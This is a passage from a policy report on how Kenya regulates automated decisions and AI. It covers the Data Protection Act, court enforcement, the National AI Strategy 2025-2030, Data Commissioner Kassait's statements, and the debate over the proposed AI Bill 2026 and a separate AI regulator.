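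The Act's definition of profiling expressly includes analysing or predicting a person's disability. Inferring a disability from someone's use of a screen reader would therefore be profiling, even if the inference didn't count as sensitive data. The Data Commissioner can also add categories of sensitive data under section 47, but Genga found that Kassait had not used this power.

Stronger protection for disability data could make discrimination harder to detect, because a lender needs to know which applicants are disabled to check whether its model rejects them unfairly. Genga therefore wants the law to classify disability data as sensitive but allow its use for auditing. The Act has no specific exception for this, although Genga thinks section 45 might permit it. The ODPC requires regular bias audits of credit models and says testing with personal data needs a lawful basis, but it doesn't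 explain how a lender should obtain disability data. For now, the gap in the definition of sensitive data may make such audits easier, because data that isn't sensitive needs only an ordinary lawful basis.

### The proposed amendment

The five rights of data subjects listed in section 26 of the Act don't include protection from automated decisions. According to *Revisiting the Data Protection Act, 2019* (Gichana, 2025), the Draft Data Protection (Amendment) Bill, 2025 would add it to the list. The Data Privacy and Governance Society of Kenya prepared the draft as part of a review by the ICT ministry and the ODPC.

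Gichana argues that people can't currently enforce the protection formally. This seems too strong, because section 35 already says that every data subject "has a right", and the ODPC can investigate infringements of any right under the Act. The amendment could still make a practical difference, because section 29 requires organisations to tell people about their section 26 rights before collecting their data. Adding automated decisions to those rights would require organisations to mention this protection too. The separate AI Bill would also let people challenge decisions and seek human intervention, according to The Standard's *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*.

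### Enforcement

Kenyan courts have enforced section 31 in two major cases, neither of which was about automated decisions. The first concerned the Huduma Card, a government digital identity card. Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan legal technology organisation, reported that Justice Jairus Ngaah quashed the decision to roll out the card in Judicial Review Application E1138 of 2020 because the state hadn't carried out an impact assessment. The judgment shows that section 31 applies to the government's flagship projects.

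In the second case, Worldcoin, the High Court ordered the deletion of the iris data and prohibited the project from collecting or processing more biometric data with its scanning device. Gichana attributes this to an absent or inadequate impact assessment. In both cases the court's orders could stop an entire project, a much more serious threat to a large company than a fine of KSh 5 million.

There is no known ODPC determination under section 35. One may exist, since Kassait said in January 2026 that the office had issued 357 determinations, according to allAfrica, but its published work has mostly concerned other problems. Unauthorised marketing and consent violations were the most prominent issues in 2024, according to Vellum's *Unauthorised marketing, consent violations top ODPC 2024 Determinations report*. Complaints against digital lenders need not involve scoring either. In the ODPC's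 *Anderson Waithaka Maina versus Payablu Credit T/A Tumacash Limited* (2026), a man complained that a lender had contacted him about a loan he had nothing to do with.

A 2023 ruling on recruitment suggests how the ODPC might handle a refusal by an algorithm. A microfinance bank had turned down a job applicant, Harrison Kisaka, without explaining why. The ODPC ruled that employers must disclose the results of a background check if they are negative (Kagonye, 2023, *Unsuccessful employees entitled to search details, says data office*). The case didn't involve an automated decision, but the ODPC would probably also object to a lender keeping an applicant's score secret.

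Another possible reason for the lack of section 35 cases is that people usually learn that a decision was automated from the written notice the organisation must send them. If a lender doesn't send one, a rejected applicant may assume that a loan officer made the decision and not think to ask for a human review.

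## The National AI Strategy and who should regulate AI

The ODPC can regulate AI only where it uses personal data. The government launched its broader plan for AI, the National AI Strategy, on 27 March 2025, according to EY's *Kenya releases the National AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). At the launch, ICT minister William Kabogo promised that Kenyans would be "architects of our digital destiny", according to the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy's *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched at the KICC, Nairobi*.

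### What the strategy plans

The strategy is mostly an industrial policy. The ministry's goal in the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) is for Kenya to lead the region in AI research, innovation and commercialisation. The plan has three pillars:

- AI digital infrastructure, including faster broadband, three data centres that can run AI and a national factory for AI chips, with the data centres and the factory due within five years;
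- data, including a national data policy, a legal framework for sharing data and open datasets for training models;
- AI research and innovation, including regional research centres, support for start-ups and a preference for Kenyan AI products in government procurement.

Governance, talent, investment and ethics support these pillars as "enablers". Some of the targets are hard to believe. A chip factory, for example, needs very reliable electricity and water, and the ministry lists inconsistent supplies of both among the obstacles to AI in Kenya.

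The data pillar could clash with the Act. The ministry wants public bodies and companies to share more data, and it will measure progress partly by the reduction in government "data silos". But purpose limitation sometimes requires records to stay separate. A public hospital and the tax authority, for example, may keep their records apart because neither has a lawful reason to see the other's. The ministry says sharing must comply with national law, but it doesn't explain how an agency should decide which records it can release for AI training.

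### Data protection and the missing AI law

Kenya has no AI law. The ministry describes the Act and several other statutes as a foundation, but "insufficient to address the complexities of AI". It considers the current system fragmented because several bodies work independently. It doesn't specify where the Act falls short.

Some Kenyans who answered the ministry's online survey wanted AI to develop before the government regulated it, while others wanted clear laws from the start. The ministry chose a gradual approach. It plans to write a national AI policy, introduce "soft" regulation and use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, to work out what rules are needed. It would develop an AI Act only "as AI matures in Kenya".

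The ODPC has almost no role in this plan, which mentions it only twice. One mention is of Linda Data, the office's platform with an AI chatbot that answers the public's questions about data protection. The other is in a table of stakeholders, where the ministry rates regulators as having high influence over the strategy but low interest in it, and lists them as a group to "keep informed", while developers, researchers and investors "must be involved". Nobody from the ODPC is listed on the strategy's working group or steering committee, although the Kenya Bureau of Standards, another regulator, had a member on the working group. ODPC staff may have contributed through the ministry's interviews and workshops.

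The ministry also gives other bodies work that the ODPC could plausibly have done. It wants a way for citizens to report concerns about AI, and names the Commission on Administrative Justice, Kenya's ombudsman, as an example of a body that might run it. The ODPC already takes complaints about AI systems that misuse personal data, so a second complaints service could confuse citizens. The ministry also proposes its own Data Governance Office.

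### Kassait's statements before and after the launch

In 2024, before the strategy came out, Kassait said Kenya would consult stakeholders on AI regulation and pick workable approaches from around the world, according to Financial Fortune Media. She wanted to prevent disruption that destroys businesses, privacy or government programmes. The Robotics Society of Kenya had recently proposed a much more restrictive bill, which would have banned people from working in AI unless they joined a new professional body. IT professionals objected strongly, and the ministry later noted in the strategy that the bill lacked meaningful support.

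Kassait was more specific about data protection regulators. In October 2024 she told the Global Privacy Assembly, an international meeting of privacy regulators, that countries should establish "single independent national data protection authorities" with broader powers and larger fines, according to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Data Commissioner Immaculate Kassait Addresses Regulatory Challenges of Disruptive Technologies* (2024). She was speaking more than a year before the AI Bill appeared, and a country can have both a single data protection authority and an AI regulator, so her remarks do not show that she opposed a separate AI regulator.

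On 3 April 2025, a week after the strategy's launch, Kassait gave an interview about a proposed AI fund to retrain workers in Africa. Its headline, *Kenya's Data Commissioner says AI can fuel Africa's growth* (CNBC Africa, 2025), suggests that she was optimistic about AI. CNBC Africa published the video with a machine-written summary that it warned might be inaccurate, so the quotation in the summary is poor evidence of what she said.

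Kassait spoke about AI again on 12 November 2025, at the Kenya AI and Software Summit in Eldoret, which the ICT ministry hosted. According to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *ODPC Joins delegates as Kenya Hosts Inaugural AI and Software Summit*, she argued that digital transformation depends on trust and that organisations should be transparent about how they collect, process and protect data. She also called for strong governance and ethical AI, but did not name a law or institution that should provide them.

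A year later, in her exit interview, she said the ODPC's guidance on AI would give organisations some direction while regulators continued to examine the technology, and that more comprehensive regulation might follow. This is allAfrica's paraphrase, which does not specify whether she meant new regulations under the Act, a separate AI law or something else.

Kassait doesn't mention the National AI Strategy in the published accounts of her Eldoret speech or exit interview, and her 2024 remarks predate it. She may have discussed it with CNBC Africa, given the timing. Her preference for starting with guidance resembles the ministry's plan for soft regulation, but that doesn't mean she endorsed the plan.

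### Dependence on foreign infrastructure

Kassait and the ministry share a concern about how much Kenya relies on foreign technology. When the interviewer asked whether Kenya had enough control over data that foreign companies hold, she replied, "It's a yes and no." She said the country had policies, including one on cloud computing, but mostly used technology that others had developed and was "always playing catch-up". This was also why she called negotiations with multinationals "lopsided". She saw the lack of local technical expertise, platforms and cloud services as part of the problem.

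The ministry similarly warns that relying on foreign data centres could expose Kenya to data exploitation and outside manipulation. It proposes building more capacity at home, partly with foreign money, and cites a $1 billion commitment from Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, to build green infrastructure and develop models for local languages. A data centre in Kenya would make it easier for the ODPC to inspect equipment or enforce an order. But if Microsoft still owned the platform, the negotiations might be nearly as lopsided as before.

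Kassait also listed the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, as unfinished business because Kenya hasn't ratified it. She wanted legal reforms to help the ODPC pursue cases across borders through mutual legal assistance, in which governments help each other gather evidence and enforce the law. Ratification could help with a company based elsewhere in Africa but would do little about one in California, because only African Union members can join the treaty. Separate agreements with the United States or the European Union would help more with the largest AI developers.

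Msafiri reports in *Kassait wins global privacy award* that Kenya has moved closer to a mutual adequacy arrangement with the EU, under which each side would accept that the other protects personal data well enough for it to flow freely between them. This could make Kenya more attractive to European companies, though it wouldn't reduce the country's dependence on their servers.

Kassait also suggested digital public infrastructure that would support public services with centrally managed, anonymised information. She hoped this would stop companies from exploiting people's details commercially. It might, but a central store would be an obvious target for hackers, and anonymisation isn't always reliable.

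### The AI Bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's AI Bill would create a regulator straight away instead of following most of the ministry's gradual approach. The Senate published it on 19 February 2026 and gave it a first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The AI Commissioner would run an independent office that could inspect systems, demand information, summon witnesses, issue enforcement notices and impose fines. The ODPC would get one seat on a committee that advises the commissioner and meets at least four times a year.

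The two offices would differ in several ways:

| | Data Commissioner | Proposed AI Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Processing of personal data | AI systems, with or without personal data |
| Term | One term of six years | Five years, renewable once |
| Checks before launch | Data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing | Risk and human rights impact assessments for high-risk AI |
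| Human intervention | Decisions based solely on automated processing, if they have legal or significant effects | Automated decisions that affect individuals |

The AI Commissioner would sort systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The EU's AI Act uses the same levels. High-risk systems would include those used in healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Their providers and deployers would have to make the systems' decisions explainable, keep datasets and documentation, and comply with the Data Protection Act.

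Launching a high-risk system without the required risk assessment would be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to KSh 5 million, up to two years in prison, or both. Breaking the disclosure rules would carry a maximum of KSh 1 million or six months in prison. These fines would deter a global technology company no more than the ODPC's do. The threat of prison might, because directors who knew about an offence and hadn't exercised due diligence to ensure compliance would also be guilty.

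The new office might be less independent than it sounds. The President could remove the commissioner for reasons including incompetence, on a Cabinet Secretary's recommendation, although the Public Service Commission would first investigate. A commissioner who wanted a second term would also have a reason to avoid upsetting the government, which uses AI itself.

### The case for a separate regulator

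Nyarangi (2026) writes in *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* that Nyamu's bill is meant to fill gaps in existing laws, including the Act. Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* adds that those laws weren't designed for AI.

The clearest gap in the ODPC's powers is AI that doesn't use personal data. The ministry's strategy mentions AI systems that recommend fertiliser to farmers. If a system used only soil and weather data and its bad advice ruined a harvest, the ODPC could not act, but the AI Commissioner could, because agriculture is one of the high-risk sectors. The Bill would also require companies to assess the effect of AI on jobs, which has little to do with privacy.

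A separate regulator could also help with decisions that humans make with heavy assistance from AI, where section 35 of the Act is weak. The Bill would require human oversight of a system's critical decisions, with a qualified person able to override its output. This requirement doesn't seem limited to fully automated decisions, so it could protect a loan applicant whose loan officer nearly always follows the system's score.

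Another argument for the proposed office is expertise. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a commentary by the law firm Oraro, says the office would centralise expertise and accountability. The ODPC has thousands of other complaints to handle and may never have enough staff who can audit a medical model.

### The case for building on the ODPC

Oraro also warns that the new office could overlap with the ODPC, and asks for a clear division of roles. Separating them would be difficult, because most AI decisions about people use personal data. If Jua Kali Credit, the ODPC's fictional lender, refused a market trader a loan, the trader could complain to the ODPC under section 35 and to the AI Commissioner about the lack of human intervention. The lender might have to complete a separate assessment for each office before launch, and the two offices could disagree on whether its human review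 was good enough.

The drafting makes this worse because, read literally, it could make the rejected trader responsible for protecting their own rights. According to Parliament's digest, "users" would have to ensure that people can get human intervention, and Oraro notes that the definition of a user includes people affected by AI systems.

The Bill requires the regulators to coordinate, according to TechCabal's *Kenya's AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (2026), a University of Nairobi briefing, argues that the Bill adds a layer of regulation without adequately explaining how that layer relates to existing law. The law firm Bowmans sees a risk of duplicate and possibly conflicting duties.

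Training data could be an example of such a conflict. The Bill would require providers of high-risk AI to keep their datasets, while the ODPC's general rule is to delete or anonymise the data after training. This duty would probably count as a lawful basis for keeping the data, but companies would then hold sensitive records for longer, which the ODPC is trying to prevent.

A new regulator also takes years to become effective. Kassait recalled that when the ODPC first wrote to institutions, some replied, "Who are you?" An AI Commissioner would start in the same position, while the ODPC already has investigators, a register of organisations and a working complaints system. Parliament could give the ODPC extra powers over AI by amending the Act. The office would still need a larger budget and expertise in matters far from privacy, such as the safety of farming advice.

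The Bill offers a possible compromise because it would let the AI Commissioner delegate any power to another regulator established by an Act of Parliament, including the ODPC. The AI Commissioner could hand over cases about individual decisions and keep the rest. However, the AI Commissioner would decide whether to delegate and on what conditions, so the ODPC couldn't count on getting this role. It would be safer to divide the powers in the law itself.

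Neither design would do much to reduce the dependence that worried Kassait. Analysts in Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* also found that the Bill has gaps on liability and data sovereignty, a country's control over its own data.

### Where the Bill and the policy stand

In July 2026 the government appeared to be pursuing AI legislation and a national AI policy at the same time. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, described it as building AI policy through a dedicated bill and tighter cybercrime law. In July and August the ICT ministry also consulted on a draft of the national AI policy promised in the strategy.

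The Bill has since stalled. A Senate committee rejected it in October because its penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation, according to Ngugi's *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (2026). On 4 December, Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026) reported that a committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with the Bill and to wait for a national policy before legislating. These may be two accounts of the same decision. The full Senate could still disagree with the committee, but no vote had been reported by early December.

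The recommendation would return Kenya to the order in the ministry's strategy, a policy first and a law later. It also implies that the policy wasn't yet final. A policy can set priorities and propose a lead office, but it can't create offences or give a regulator new powers. Unless Parliament legislates, the ODPC, under Kassait's successor, will have to keep regulating AI through the Act.

Neither Kassait nor the ODPC is known to have commented publicly on the Bill or the draft policy. Both texts could affect the office's powers, so it had good reason to make a submission to the Senate committee or the ministry, and it may have done so.
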